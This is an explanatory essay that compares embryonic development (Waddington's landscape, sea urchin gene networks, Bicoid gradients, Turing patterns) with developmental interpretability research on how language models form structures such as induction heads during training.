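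### Exact replay, but no cells to follow

When biologists kill a cell in one worm, they have to compare that worm with others, which works because worms develop so similarly. Researchers with the data, seeds and software can repeat a training run with one thing changed and everything else the same. Lee and colleagues reran one of their models and reproduced it bit for bit. Rerunning training with one change is a better experiment for causal questions about a single history than any embryologist has had, although few developers of leading models publish what outsiders would need to do it.

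Sulston's chart applies to nearly every *C. elegans*, whereas a ranking of training texts may apply only to the run that produced it. The worm is also already divided into cells, while in a network researchers have to choose what to follow. They can follow a weight, though its function may change during training, or a feature, which keeps its function even if the direction that represents it changes. Each choice can produce a different history of the same model.

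Replaying training from an early checkpoint could at least test particular claims of descent. If a multilingual feature in BLOOM grew out of an English one, suppressing the English feature during the replay should delay the multilingual feature or prevent it from forming. If the multilingual feature still appears at the usual time, the English feature probably wasn't its ancestor in any useful sense.

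## Stages and branching points in embryos and in training

A complete cell lineage shows when two sister cells took different paths, and a series of checkpoints shows roughly when a model gained a skill, but neither explains why development has forks and stages. Biologists usually explain them by proposing that a cell has only a few stable states, and that signals create or remove these states as the embryo develops. Some interpretability researchers have adopted this idea and ask whether networks also acquire their parts in distinct steps.

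### Waddington's hillside

In 1957 Conrad Waddington drew a cell as a ball at the top of a hillside. As the ball rolls down, its valley forks again and again, and each valley at the bottom stands for a type of cell. The valleys have steep sides to show that a slightly disturbed cell usually returns to its course. A companion drawing shows the hillside from below, pulled into shape by ropes that run to pegs. The pegs stand for genes, and one gene can affect several valleys.

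The drawing makes no predictions by itself. To get some, biologists write equations for how the levels of a cell's proteins change. The simplest example is the toggle switch mentioned earlier, whose two genes repress each other. If *x* and *y* are the levels of their proteins, then

d*x*/d*t* = *a*/(1 + *y*ⁿ) − *x*

d*y*/d*t* = *a*/(1 + *x*ⁿ) − *y*

In each equation the fraction is the rate of production, which can't exceed *a* and falls as the other protein builds up. The subtracted term is the rate of breakdown. The exponent *n* sets how sharply repression takes hold. With *n* = 2, the cell can settle in these states:

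| *a* | Stable states (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.68, 0.68) |
| 2 | (1, 1) |
| 2.5 | (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) |
| 4 | (3.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 3.73) |

Below *a* = 2, every cell ends up with equal amounts of both proteins. Above it, each cell ends up with more of one than the other. At *a* = 2.5 a balanced state still exists, at about (1.11, 1.11), but it is unstable, so small imbalances grow. In a cell at (1.5, 0.8), *x* rises and *y* falls until the cell reaches (2, 0.5). Mathematicians call the change at *a* = 2 a bifurcation. A smooth increase in *a* is enough to cause it, so a fork in development doesn't require a sudden event. The response must be steep enough, though, because with *n* = 1 the single state never splits, however large *a* becomes.

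In 2022 Meritxell Sáez and colleagues fitted a landscape of this kind to mouse embryonic stem cells, which can become nerve or mesoderm depending on the signals they receive. They exposed the cells to different combinations of signals and counted how many were in each state over several days. They wrote equations for a surface with a valley for each state, without modeling individual genes. They let the signals tilt the surface and adjusted it to match the counts. The fitted landscape predicted the outcomes of other combinations of signals.

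The landscape also has two kinds of fork. In one, the starting valley has two exits, and the signals determine which is easier to take. In the other, the starting valley has one exit, and the signals switch which valley that exit leads to. The landscape predicts well but reveals little about which molecules are responsible.

### When a disturbance does the most harm

On Waddington's hillside, a small push has its largest lasting effect near a fork, because the valley sides further down return the ball to its course. Embryos have critical periods, when the same disturbance does far more harm than at other times. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused birth defects mainly when they took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception. Early in this period it tended to damage the ears, and later the arms and then the legs. However, an organ may be vulnerable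 simply because it is forming, so critical periods alone don't prove that development has forks.

Neural networks have critical periods too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alessandro Achille and colleagues in which poor data caused permanent deficits early in training but not later. In one experiment, the researchers began by training an image classifier on blurred images. If they kept the blur for too long, the network never fully recovered, even after long training on sharp images. Turning the images upside down for the same period did no lasting harm.

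Researchers can also test for forks directly. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies with different random noise. They then measured the loss of mixtures of the two final sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − *t*) × (weights of copy A) + *t* × (weights of copy B)

If both copies have a loss of 2 but the mixture at *t* = 0.5 has a loss of 5, there is a ridge between them. Ridges could appear between copies that separated early in training, but usually not between copies that separated later, when the network had apparently settled into one valley.

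### Two different landscapes

The loss surface and Waddington's hillside both have valleys and ridges, but a position on each represents something different. A position on the hillside is a cell's state, such as its levels of *x* and *y*, and the genome stays the same as the cell moves. A position on the loss surface is a complete set of weights. If the weights correspond to a genome, moving across the loss surface resembles changing the genome.

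In Waddington's landscape, many cells travel down the same hillside, and an embryo needs some of them in every valley. A training run follows only one path, so researchers find other valleys by training again. Height in training is the loss, and training follows its slope, but Waddington's height is part of a drawing. No height function has slopes that exactly match the toggle-switch equations.

The activations during a single run are a closer match for a cell's state, because the weights stay fixed while the model settles on "he" or "she". But a transformer applies each layer only once per token, whereas a cell can take days to settle.

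### The case for studying transitions

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying networks by how they form, an approach they named after developmental biology. Their working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, or sudden changes of organization, that researchers could explain a trained model one transition at a time. They expected transitions to be easy to detect and to recur across networks, much as every mouse has the same organs in the same places.

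They also listed four ways the programme could fail. Transitions might account for only a few important structures, with everything else forming gradually. They might happen so often that researchers can't decide which ones to study. Each might involve most of the network. Or the structures that form might be too isolated from one another to explain the network as a whole.

In a comment, John Wentworth argued that sudden changes deserve attention even if they are rare, because they can surprise people, who could see where behaviour was heading if it changed slowly. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, wasn't convinced that transitions should be the main object of study and put more weight on explaining how networks generalize.

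### How tightly the data fix the weights

To detect transitions, the group mostly uses the local learning coefficient, *λ*, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Consider all the weights near a trained network's own that raise its loss by less than a tolerance *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

volume ∝ *ε*^*λ*

In a network with two weights, if the loss rises as *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* = 1. If the loss depends only on *w*₁², the region is a strip of width 2√*ε*, so *λ* = 1/2. Making the tolerance *ε* a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Real networks have too many weights to measure the region's volume, so researchers take random steps near the trained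 weights and record how much the loss rises on average.

The theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. With *n* training examples, Bayesian inference favours whichever solution has the lowest value of approximately

*n* × loss + *λ* ln *n*

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.6 and a *λ* of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.5 and a *λ* of 50. With 1,000 examples, the total is 669 for the simple solution and 845 for the complex one, which favours the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 6,092 and 5,461, which favours the complex one. The preferred solution can therefore change abruptly as the number of examples grows.

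But gradient descent, unlike Bayesian inference, never compares distant solutions. Hoogland and colleagues present the link between the two kinds of transition as a conjecture, and Kosoy considers it one of the theory's main missing pieces.

### The induction transition and five stages

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training, and their results did the most to inspire the programme. To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that in every model with more than one layer, this benefit rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5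 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried dividing a training run into stages without deciding beforehand what to look for. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model and drew a boundary wherever the curve of estimates levelled off. They looked for matching changes in the model only after they had drawn the boundaries.

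| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | To use positions and predict common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that record the previous token begin to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and earlier text becomes useful |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change identified |

Four of the five stages therefore had an interpretation, and training runs from other random seeds divided into similar stages. But the induction circuit's formation was more like a stage of chick development than a jump. It took about 10,000 steps, a fifth of the run, and the circuit's heads had started working together before that.

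The coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, although it rises in the theory's standard transitions. In a second model, trained on regression problems, the coefficient fell while the model got better at typical inputs and worse at unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link between the coefficient and the model's structure has not yet been established.

### *Embryology of a Language Model*

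*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison with embryos furthest. It studies the same small model, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It compares each token in its context to a cell, and a list of 16 numbers, one per head, to that cell's gene activity.

Each number is a susceptibility, which measures how a head is involved in predicting that token. To estimate it, the researchers make many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that do little harm. For each change they record *φ*, the rise in the model's overall loss *L* due to that head, and ℓ, the loss on the token in question. Then

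susceptibility = −covariance(*φ*, ℓ − *L*)

Suppose three changes give *φ* values of 1, 2 and 3. If ℓ − *L* is 0, 1 and 2, the covariance is 2/3 and the susceptibility is −2/3. Changes that damage the head also damage this prediction in particular, so the head probably supports it. If ℓ − *L* is instead 0, −1 and −2, the susceptibility is 2/3, and the head probably suppresses the token.

The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens and plotted them at four checkpoints using UMAP. UMAP reduces many dimensions to two or three and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They call the resulting long, thin shape the rainbow serpent, because different kinds of token form coloured bands along it.

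The serpent is thin because the tokens differ mainly in one respect. The first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, accounted for 98.81 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end. A token's position along this component depends on the token's average susceptibility across all the heads. The second component accounted for 2.62 percent at the end, but it separates tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens. As the induction heads formed, its share of the variance among those repeated tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent, and the serpent grew thicker from back to belly.

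The picture also showed a structure nobody had been looking for, which the researchers call a spacing fin. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. The number of preceding spaces generally increases towards the fin's outer edge, so the model seems to count them, though the researchers don't know how. They suspect that the fin is prominent partly because their tokenizer often makes a space a separate token.

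Models trained from three other random seeds had much the same layout, which the researchers call a universal body plan, but the roles of individual heads differed. For example, the induction heads were the seventh and eighth in the second layer of the original model, but in another model the induction head was the first in that layer. The fin also developed differently. In two of the four models it separated from the main body and later rejoined it, while in the other two it never separated.

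### What the anatomical words add

The serpent in Wang and colleagues' plot is closer to a cell atlas than to an embryo, because its points don't divide or inherit anything from one another. An embryo's head and tail are structures with causes, such as the Bicoid gradient in the fly. The serpent's head is only the end of the plot where attention heads tend to suppress tokens. When Wang and colleagues write that tokens migrate, they mean that the model's response to those tokens changed.

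Still, the comparison was useful for searching. The researchers first checked that the picture showed the induction circuit, which they already knew about, then looked for other large changes and found the fin.

UMAP can distort distances between far-apart points, and it tends to draw dense and sparse regions as equally dense. Wang and colleagues tried a wide range of settings and ignored anything that didn't appear in all of them. They also plotted the first three principal components directly, and the fin was not visible in that plot. Those components account for 98.39 percent of the variance, so the fin, the serpent's most striking feature, seems to depend on the remaining 1.6 percent.

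Evidence other than the UMAP plot also supports the fin, because the average susceptibilities, which are measured without UMAP, change with the number of preceding spaces. But the fin's size in the UMAP plot is a poor guide to how much it matters in the model.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using UMAP only for illustration. They searched the original data from the language model Pythia-14M for groups of neighbouring points and found 510 that people could interpret, such as left brackets in mathematical functions. Half of these groups matched sparse autoencoder features from a larger model, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

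### Changing the course of training

One structure may appear before another without causing it, so researchers also intervene during training. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could use information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models made this transition earlier in training. This is much better evidence than timing alone that the circuit produces the ability to use earlier text in this way.

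In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held chosen activations fixed throughout training while the rest of the network learned. Their two-layer transformers saw two labelled images and then had to label a third that matched one of them. Accuracy stayed at 50 percent for a while, then quickly rose to almost 100 percent.

The researchers fixed different activations and so traced the jump to three parts that each developed smoothly. One of them copies the label to the output, which people had assumed was easy to learn. Parts that develop gradually can produce a jump if performance depends on the product of their strengths. If all three strengths are 0.3, the product is 0.03, and if all three are 0.9, it is 0.73. Singh and colleagues also switched off all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training. Whichever head remained could still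 learn the task, but more slowly.

Early in training, language models that fill in missing words normally develop attention heads that follow grammatical relations, and shortly afterwards they improve at grammar. In 2024 Angelica Chen and colleagues suppressed these heads, which delayed the improvement. But when the researchers suppressed them only briefly, the final model was better, apparently because the heads compete with other useful strategies.

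Changing the training data can also redirect development. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to emphasize when training the 3-million-parameter model again. Giving more weight to tokens associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Wang and Murfet also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters. These experiments show that the fin responds predictably to the data, which the original pictures could not show.

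In their other experiment, the researchers came closer to choosing a branch. A network trained to judge whether brackets balance can learn to check either that they are properly nested or only that there are equal numbers of each kind. Both methods give perfect answers on the training examples, but only the first correctly rejects ")(". The researchers calculated which examples would raise the local learning coefficient of the unwanted method. Adding more of these examples to the training data reshaped the loss surface, much as signals reshape Waddington's hillside, and changed the proportion of retrained networks that learned each method.

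### Gradual change and larger models

Whether training looks sudden depends partly on the measurement. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per token, that rises to about 60 percent, so a moderate improvement looks like a leap. Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some reported jumps but not all, since others appear in continuous measures. Conversely, Biderman and colleagues cite research that split the loss by type of example and found sudden improvements in particular skills that the smooth overall average had hidden.

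The same caution applies to a skill that appears late in larger models. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on stories in which a character may not know that someone has moved an object. The models generally learned to report where the object was before they learned to predict where the character would look.

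Near the end of the largest model's initial training, its accuracy suddenly rose on some stories in which the character was mistaken, while it fell on some in which the character knew the truth. A general shift towards naming the object's first location would produce both changes, so the jump may not reflect a new ability to track beliefs.

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun tested the geometric approach on all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first identified 26 heads and MLPs that help the model match brackets, which it learns gradually and never masters. Then they measured how steeply the loss rises around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs.

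Ji and colleagues found that changes in this steepness had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the same part. The correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when they compared each part with the typical trend for the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects changes across the whole network and doesn't show which part is forming. Another measure, based on each part's output, was much more specific to individual parts. They also found that the usual sampling method moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the area close to the trained network.

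So far, researchers have mostly recognized transitions in training after they happened. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict one in advance. Sáez and colleagues could use their landscape to predict what stem cells would do under new combinations of signals, but they had fitted it to many dishes of cells making the same few choices.

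## Models of the whole system: gene networks and circuits in language models

Many models of development contain named genes, unlike the stem cell landscape. Some biologists draw a wiring diagram of all the genes that control a process and the connections between them. Others write a short equation for one part of the process, such as where a boundary forms. Interpretability researchers have built models of both kinds. In either field, a model can give the right answers without working the way the real system does.

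### The control DNA of one gene

Eric Davidson's group at Caltech began with single genes. One was *endo16*, which is active in the sea urchin's gut. *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?* (Istrail and Peter, 2019) describes how the group studied the gene's control DNA, the stretch, usually nearby, where transcription factors attach. The researchers joined 2,300 letters of DNA from beside *endo16* to a reporter gene, whose product is easy to detect, and injected the joined DNA into embryos. The reporter became active where *endo16* normally is.

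They then cut the stretch into seven modules, A to G, and tested these alone and in combination. The modules contain more than 30 attachment sites for 13 transcription factors. A, B and G each activated the reporter in the endoderm, but also in some places where it should have been off. Adding E or F turned the reporter off in the ectoderm. Turning it off in the cells that build the skeleton required both C and D.

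The effects of the modules didn't simply add up. Module A multiplied the output of B by four, and mutating certain sites in A halved the combined output. The repressing modules also had no effect unless A was present. Although A by itself is an activator, removing it from the full stretch of DNA should therefore reduce the gene's activity in the gut and let the gene become active in the wrong tissues.

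### From one gene to fifty

About 50 transcription factors, signals and receptors help form the sea urchin's endoderm and mesoderm in the first 30 hours. To find the connections between them, researchers blocked each one and measured the activity of all the others. *Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins and what we can learn from them* (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016) credits Davidson's laboratory with leading this work and many others with contributing.

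If blocking gene A lowers the activity of gene C, A may act on C directly or through other genes. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by studying C's control DNA. If A acts directly, this DNA must contain a site where A's protein attaches, and mutating that site should affect C in the same way as blocking A. The experiments also suggest a logical rule for each gene, such as C = A AND B if C needs both A and B.

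Istrail and Peter give an example with three genes from the mesoderm. Delta is a signal from neighbouring cells, and each gene takes an hour to affect the next:

*gcm* is on if Delta is present, OR if *gcm* AND *six1/2* were both on an hour ago

*gatae* is on if *gcm* was on an hour ago

*six1/2* is on if *gatae* was on an hour ago

| Hour | Genes on after a one-hour signal | Genes on after a four-hour signal |
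|---|---|---|
| 0 | *gcm* | *gcm* |
| 1 | *gatae* | *gcm*, *gatae* |
| 2 | *six1/2* | all three |
| 3 | none | all three |
| 4 and later | none | all three |

A short signal passes through the three genes and disappears. A longer one leaves them on permanently because, by the time it ends, the genes are keeping one another active. In the real embryo, Delta also lasts only a few hours, and the loop preserves its effect.

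### The 2012 computation

*Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (2012), by Isabelle Peter, Emmanuel Faure and Davidson, turned the whole diagram into a program of this kind. The program had a logical rule for each gene, and it included the factors that the mother leaves in the egg and the changing relative positions of four regions of the embryo. It calculated which genes were on in each region at every hour up to the start of gastrulation.

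*The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a review on the Node, a website for developmental biologists, reports that the computed patterns of 33 genes matched the observed ones with two exceptions. The program switched one gene on in an extra region and left another, *wnt8*, on for too long, probably because the diagram lacked some of their inputs.

Nearly every connection in the program had the same three-hour delay. Davidson and a colleague had calculated this figure in 2003 from the rates at which sea urchin cells make RNA and protein, so the team didn't choose it to improve the fit. When they tried four hours, the timing of many genes was badly wrong.

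The team also altered the simulated embryo. When they removed Delta from the skeleton-forming cells, the neighbouring mesoderm stopped expressing *gatae* and *gcm* and switched on endoderm genes, as it does in real embryos. They also imitated a classic graft by Sven Hörstadius, who had moved skeleton-forming cells to the opposite end of a sea urchin embryo and obtained a second gut. When they gave the simulated cells at that end the maternal factors that skeleton-forming cells inherit, three rings of cells formed around them, one with the gene activity of mesoderm and two with that of endoderm.

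Some of these successes are better evidence than others. The researchers had worked out the rules from experiments that blocked genes, so the program ought to reproduce the effects of blocking *delta*. The simulated graft is a harder test because the researchers had not used grafts to write the rules, but they already knew what the result should be. A stricter test would be a prediction that nobody had checked. The program made some, including that the loss of Delta would also affect two genes, *genex* and *j(suh)*, but nobody had tested these predictions in the laboratory at the time of the Node's review.

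### An outside test of the diagram

Kühn, Wierling and colleagues (2009), an independent group, had tested an earlier (2007) version of the diagram. In *Monte Carlo analysis of an ODE Model of the Sea Urchin Endomesoderm Network*, they converted it into equations with continuous levels of RNA and protein. Nobody had measured most of the rates, so they ran the equations with many random sets of rates. They simulated blocking or overproducing a gene and looked for effects that appeared under most of the sets. Such effects should come from the network's wiring and not from particular rates.

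About 48 percent of these effects agreed with experiments, compared with 23.5 percent for networks with randomized wiring. Even a correct wiring diagram wouldn't score 100 percent, since some real effects depend on the rates. Kühn and colleagues estimated that it would score about 74 percent, based on a smaller network whose wiring they knew was right because they had generated the data from it.

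So the diagram contained a lot of real information but fell well short of the best possible score. Some of the shortfall may come from simplifying each region to a single cell with fixed outside signals, and from generally assuming that any one of a gene's activators was enough to switch it on. The 2012 program had a revised diagram, specific rules and signals between regions, so the 48 percent figure doesn't apply to it.

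*A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* (2023) later described a similar program for another animal, a sea squirt. The researchers derived a logical rule for the gene *Nodal* from its activity under various conditions. The rule implied that *Nodal* should be off in a normal 16-cell embryo but that certain treatments would switch it on in particular cells, and experiments confirmed this.

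### Wiring patterns that recur

A diagram with hundreds of genes is hard to read, so some biologists look for recurring patterns, called motifs. John Wentworth's *Book Review* (2019) summarizes the best-known results, from a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon, and treats them as evidence that people can understand evolved systems. In a network of 424 nodes and 519 connections from the bacterium *E. coli*, Alon counted 40 genes that regulate themselves, while only about 1.2 would be expected if the connections were random.

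The University of Helsinki's *Lecture 5* (2009) explains the second number. A random connection from a gene is equally likely to end at any of the *N* genes, including the one it started from, so the chance that it forms a loop is 1/*N*. With *E* connections,

expected self-regulating genes = *E*/*N* = 519/424 ≈ 1.2

The standard deviation is about 1.1, so the real count is roughly 35 standard deviations above the expected one. In 34 of the 40 cases, the gene represses itself. This lets a cell make a protein quickly and stop when there is enough, so the protein reaches the right level sooner than it would with slow, steady production.

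The other famous pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X controls gene Y and both control gene Z. The network contains 42 of these loops, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. If Z needs both X and Y, the loop can filter out brief signals. For example, if Y takes ten minutes to build up, a five-minute burst of X ends before there is enough Y to switch on Z.

Completely random wiring is a weak baseline, because in real networks a few transcription factors control a great many genes. In 2002 Ron Milo and colleagues shuffled the connections while keeping the number at each gene the same. The shuffled networks had around seven feed-forward loops, still far fewer than in the real network. But *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* points out that an excess of a pattern doesn't show that natural selection favoured each example of it as a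 working unit.

The pattern of connections also does not settle what a circuit does. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) modelled the bi-fan, in which two genes control the same two others, and concluded from its range of behaviour that structure does not determine function. Istrail and Peter put more weight on structure. They attribute the shared function of loops like the one around *gcm* to the wiring, because such loops occur in many developing tissues, usually after a temporary signal and with different transcription factors each time. The toggle switch suggests how both views can be right. Its wiring makes two stable states possible, but whether it has them depends on how strongly the genes act.

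Peter, Faure and Davidson's program can't represent such differences, because its genes are either on or off. Deichmann (2023), in *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, writes that Davidson used continuous levels in the 1990s, but the measurements needed to make such models predictive didn't exist. Deichmann also reports the developmental biologist James Briscoe's objection that diagrams understate the importance of quantities, which matter most where there is feedback.

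### A boundary that moved too little

The fly embryo is the obvious place to look for a quantitative theory, since the amount of Bicoid around a nucleus affects which genes it uses. In 1969 Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells find out where they are from the concentration of a substance that varies across the tissue. Biologists call such a substance a morphogen. If its concentration is *C*₀ at the head end and falls off exponentially over a characteristic distance *L*, then at distance *x* from that end it is

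*C*(*x*) = *C*₀*e*^(−*x*/*L*)

Suppose that a gene is on wherever the concentration exceeds a threshold *T*. Setting *C*(*x*) = *T* gives the position of the gene's boundary:

*x* = *L* ln(*C*₀/*T*)

Doubling *C*₀ adds *L* ln 2 to this, whatever the threshold is. For Bicoid, *L* is about 100 micrometres, a fifth of the egg's length. The boundary should therefore move about 69 micrometres towards the tail, or 14 percent of the egg's length.

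In 1988 Driever and Nüsslein-Volhard changed the number of copies of *bicoid* in mother flies, and features of their embryos moved in the expected direction. Later measurements showed that these features moved less than the formula predicts. In 2013 Feng Liu, Alexander Morrison and Thomas Gregor located the cephalic furrow, a fold that marks the back of the future head, in embryos whose Bicoid levels differed by up to a factor of five. The Bicoid concentration at the furrow differed by a factor of two between embryos, but it would have been the same in all of them if a fixed threshold determined the furrow's position.

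By the formula, a fivefold increase should move the furrow by *L* ln 5, or 1.61*L*. If the furrow stops where the concentration is twice the usual value, it has moved only *L* ln(5/2), or 0.92*L*, which is a little over half the predicted distance.

Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries of Bicoid's target genes were at first close to the positions the threshold rule predicted, then moved back towards their normal places as the embryo developed. This correction depended on the separate maternal systems that pattern the abdomen and the tips of the body. The embryo starts with something like Wolpert's rule, and interactions among the genes then adjust the result.

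Other disturbances move the boundaries even less. In *Evolution of larval segment position across 12 Drosophila species*, Kalay, Atallah and colleagues (2020) describe earlier experiments on the boundary of *hunchback*, a gap gene that Bicoid activates. Mutations in important maternal genes, the loss of whole chromosomes and large changes in temperature had little or no effect on the boundary's relative position. In another experiment, researchers kept the two halves of an embryo at different temperatures. The halves developed at different speeds, but the stripes of gene activity still formed in the right places.

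### Reading a position from four genes

If the gap genes correct one another's boundaries, their combined levels might say more about position than Bicoid does. Mariela Petkova and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Decoding of Cellular Identities in a Genetic Network* (2019). They measured the proteins of four gap genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* and *knirps*, in many normal embryos. This gave them the average levels at each position and how much the levels vary between embryos. They then used Bayes' rule to work backwards from a set of levels *g* to a position:

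probability of position *x*, given *g* ∝ probability of *g* at position *x*

With one gene, the error in position is roughly the variation in the gene's level divided by how steeply the level changes along the egg. If the level varies by 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for every 1 percent of the egg's length, the error is 2 percent of the length. One gene can also be ambiguous. The level of *Krüppel* rises and then falls along the egg, so the same level occurs in two places. Additional genes help with both problems. Four genes that each gave an independent error of 2 percent would together give an error of 1 percent. Petkova and colleagues found that the four real genes give position to within about 1 percent of the egg's length, which is enough to tell neighbouring cells apart.

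They had built this decoder using only data from normal embryos. They then measured gap gene levels in mutants that lacked one or more of the maternal signals, and used the decoder to find which normal position each nucleus's levels corresponded to. If a stripe of pair-rule gene activity normally forms at that position, they predicted that the mutant would form the stripe at the nucleus's actual location. The predictions matched the displaced and missing stripes in the mutants, with no adjustable parameters.

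This is a better test than most tests of the sea urchin program, because the decoder used no data from the mutants' stripes. But the decoder covers much less of development. It needs measurements of a mutant's gap gene expression to predict the stripes, so it doesn't explain how losing a maternal signal changes that expression. It also doesn't explain how the control DNA of the pair-rule genes responds as if it were performing the calculation.

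Thomas Sokolowski and colleagues addressed the first gap in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, first released in 2023. They wrote a model of the gap genes with more than 50 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly each gene affects the others. They searched for the values that would make the gene levels as informative as possible about position, given a realistic limit on the number of molecules, rather than fitting them to data from the fly. The best networks resembled the real one in their wiring and patterns of activity.

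The researchers still supplied a lot of the biology, including the maternal gradients and the number of gap genes. They also suggest that the problem may have several good solutions, and that related species may use different ones. But for the parameters that the search did determine, the principle gives a reason for their values, which the sea urchin diagram isn't meant to do.

### Turing's stripes

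A morphogen gradient needs a source at one end. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a pattern could also arise in uniform tissue, if two substances affect each other and spread at different speeds. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which an activator and an inhibitor exceed their uniform levels. One example is

d*a*/d*t* = *a* − 2*b* + (effect of *a* spreading)

d*b*/d*t* = 2*a* − 3*b* + (effect of *b* spreading)

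If neither substance spreads, a small bump in the activator dies away, because the extra activator produces inhibitor that suppresses it. But if the inhibitor spreads so fast that it hardly accumulates at the bump, *b* stays close to 0 there, the first equation becomes roughly d*a*/d*t* = *a*, and the bump grows. The inhibitor it produces suppresses the activator in the surrounding tissue, so the next peak has to form some distance away, and a row of evenly spaced spots or stripes develops.

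Flies don't make the stripes of their embryos in the way equations of this type describe, although the stripes looked like an ideal case and Hans Meinhardt reproduced them with such equations. In *Making Stripes Inelegantly* (1989), Michael Akam argued that gap genes control individual stripes separately, so the regular spacing is misleading. Deichmann quotes Davidson on Meinhardt: "He explained it perfectly, except it doesn't happen to be how it works." The evidence against the model came from experiments that removed pieces of DNA.

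Turing's idea has had more success explaining how fingers and toes form. In the early limb of a mouse, the gene *Sox9* is active in stripes that will become digits. In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues proposed that *Sox9* forms a Turing system with two families of signals, Bmp and Wnt, and simulated it on the outline of a growing limb. In limbs they treated in the laboratory, drugs that blocked Bmp removed the *Sox9* stripes, and drugs that blocked Wnt let *Sox9* spread into the gaps between them. The simulation reproduced both results.

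In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues had already tested the spacing in mice that had extra digits because they lacked the gene *Gli3*. As the researchers removed more copies of certain Hox genes, the digits became thinner, closer together and more numerous. A Turing system can produce this result if the Hox genes affect the distance between peaks. It would be hard to explain if each digit had its own instructions, as each stripe in the fly does.

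Even here the match isn't complete. Deichmann considers some of the digit model's assumptions speculative because they come from mathematics rather than experiment. The ridges on the roof of a mouse's mouth are probably another Turing system, but they involve five signalling pathways where the mathematics requires only two. A theory of stripes also leaves most of the embryo unexplained. Turing said of the zebra that "the stripes are easy but what about the horse part?", as Francis Crick remembered it.

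### Attribution graphs

The most ambitious wiring diagrams of a language model so far resemble Davidson's more than Turing's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, presents attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each graph traces how the model gets from one prompt to one next token.

They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of copying activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose parts are features that people can try to interpret.

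The replacement model makes mistakes. In a companion paper, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues reported that their best one for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add a correction at each layer and position:

error term = (true MLP output) − (sum of the features' contributions)

If one coordinate of the true output is 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. They also fix the attention heads' weightings, and the rescaling steps, at the values they had when the original model read the prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output. With these things fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and each earlier feature's share of it is

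contribution = (strength of the earlier feature) × (weight between the two)

The graph has a node for each active feature, token and error term, and an arrow for each contribution one node makes to another. The researchers remove the weakest parts and group similar features by hand.

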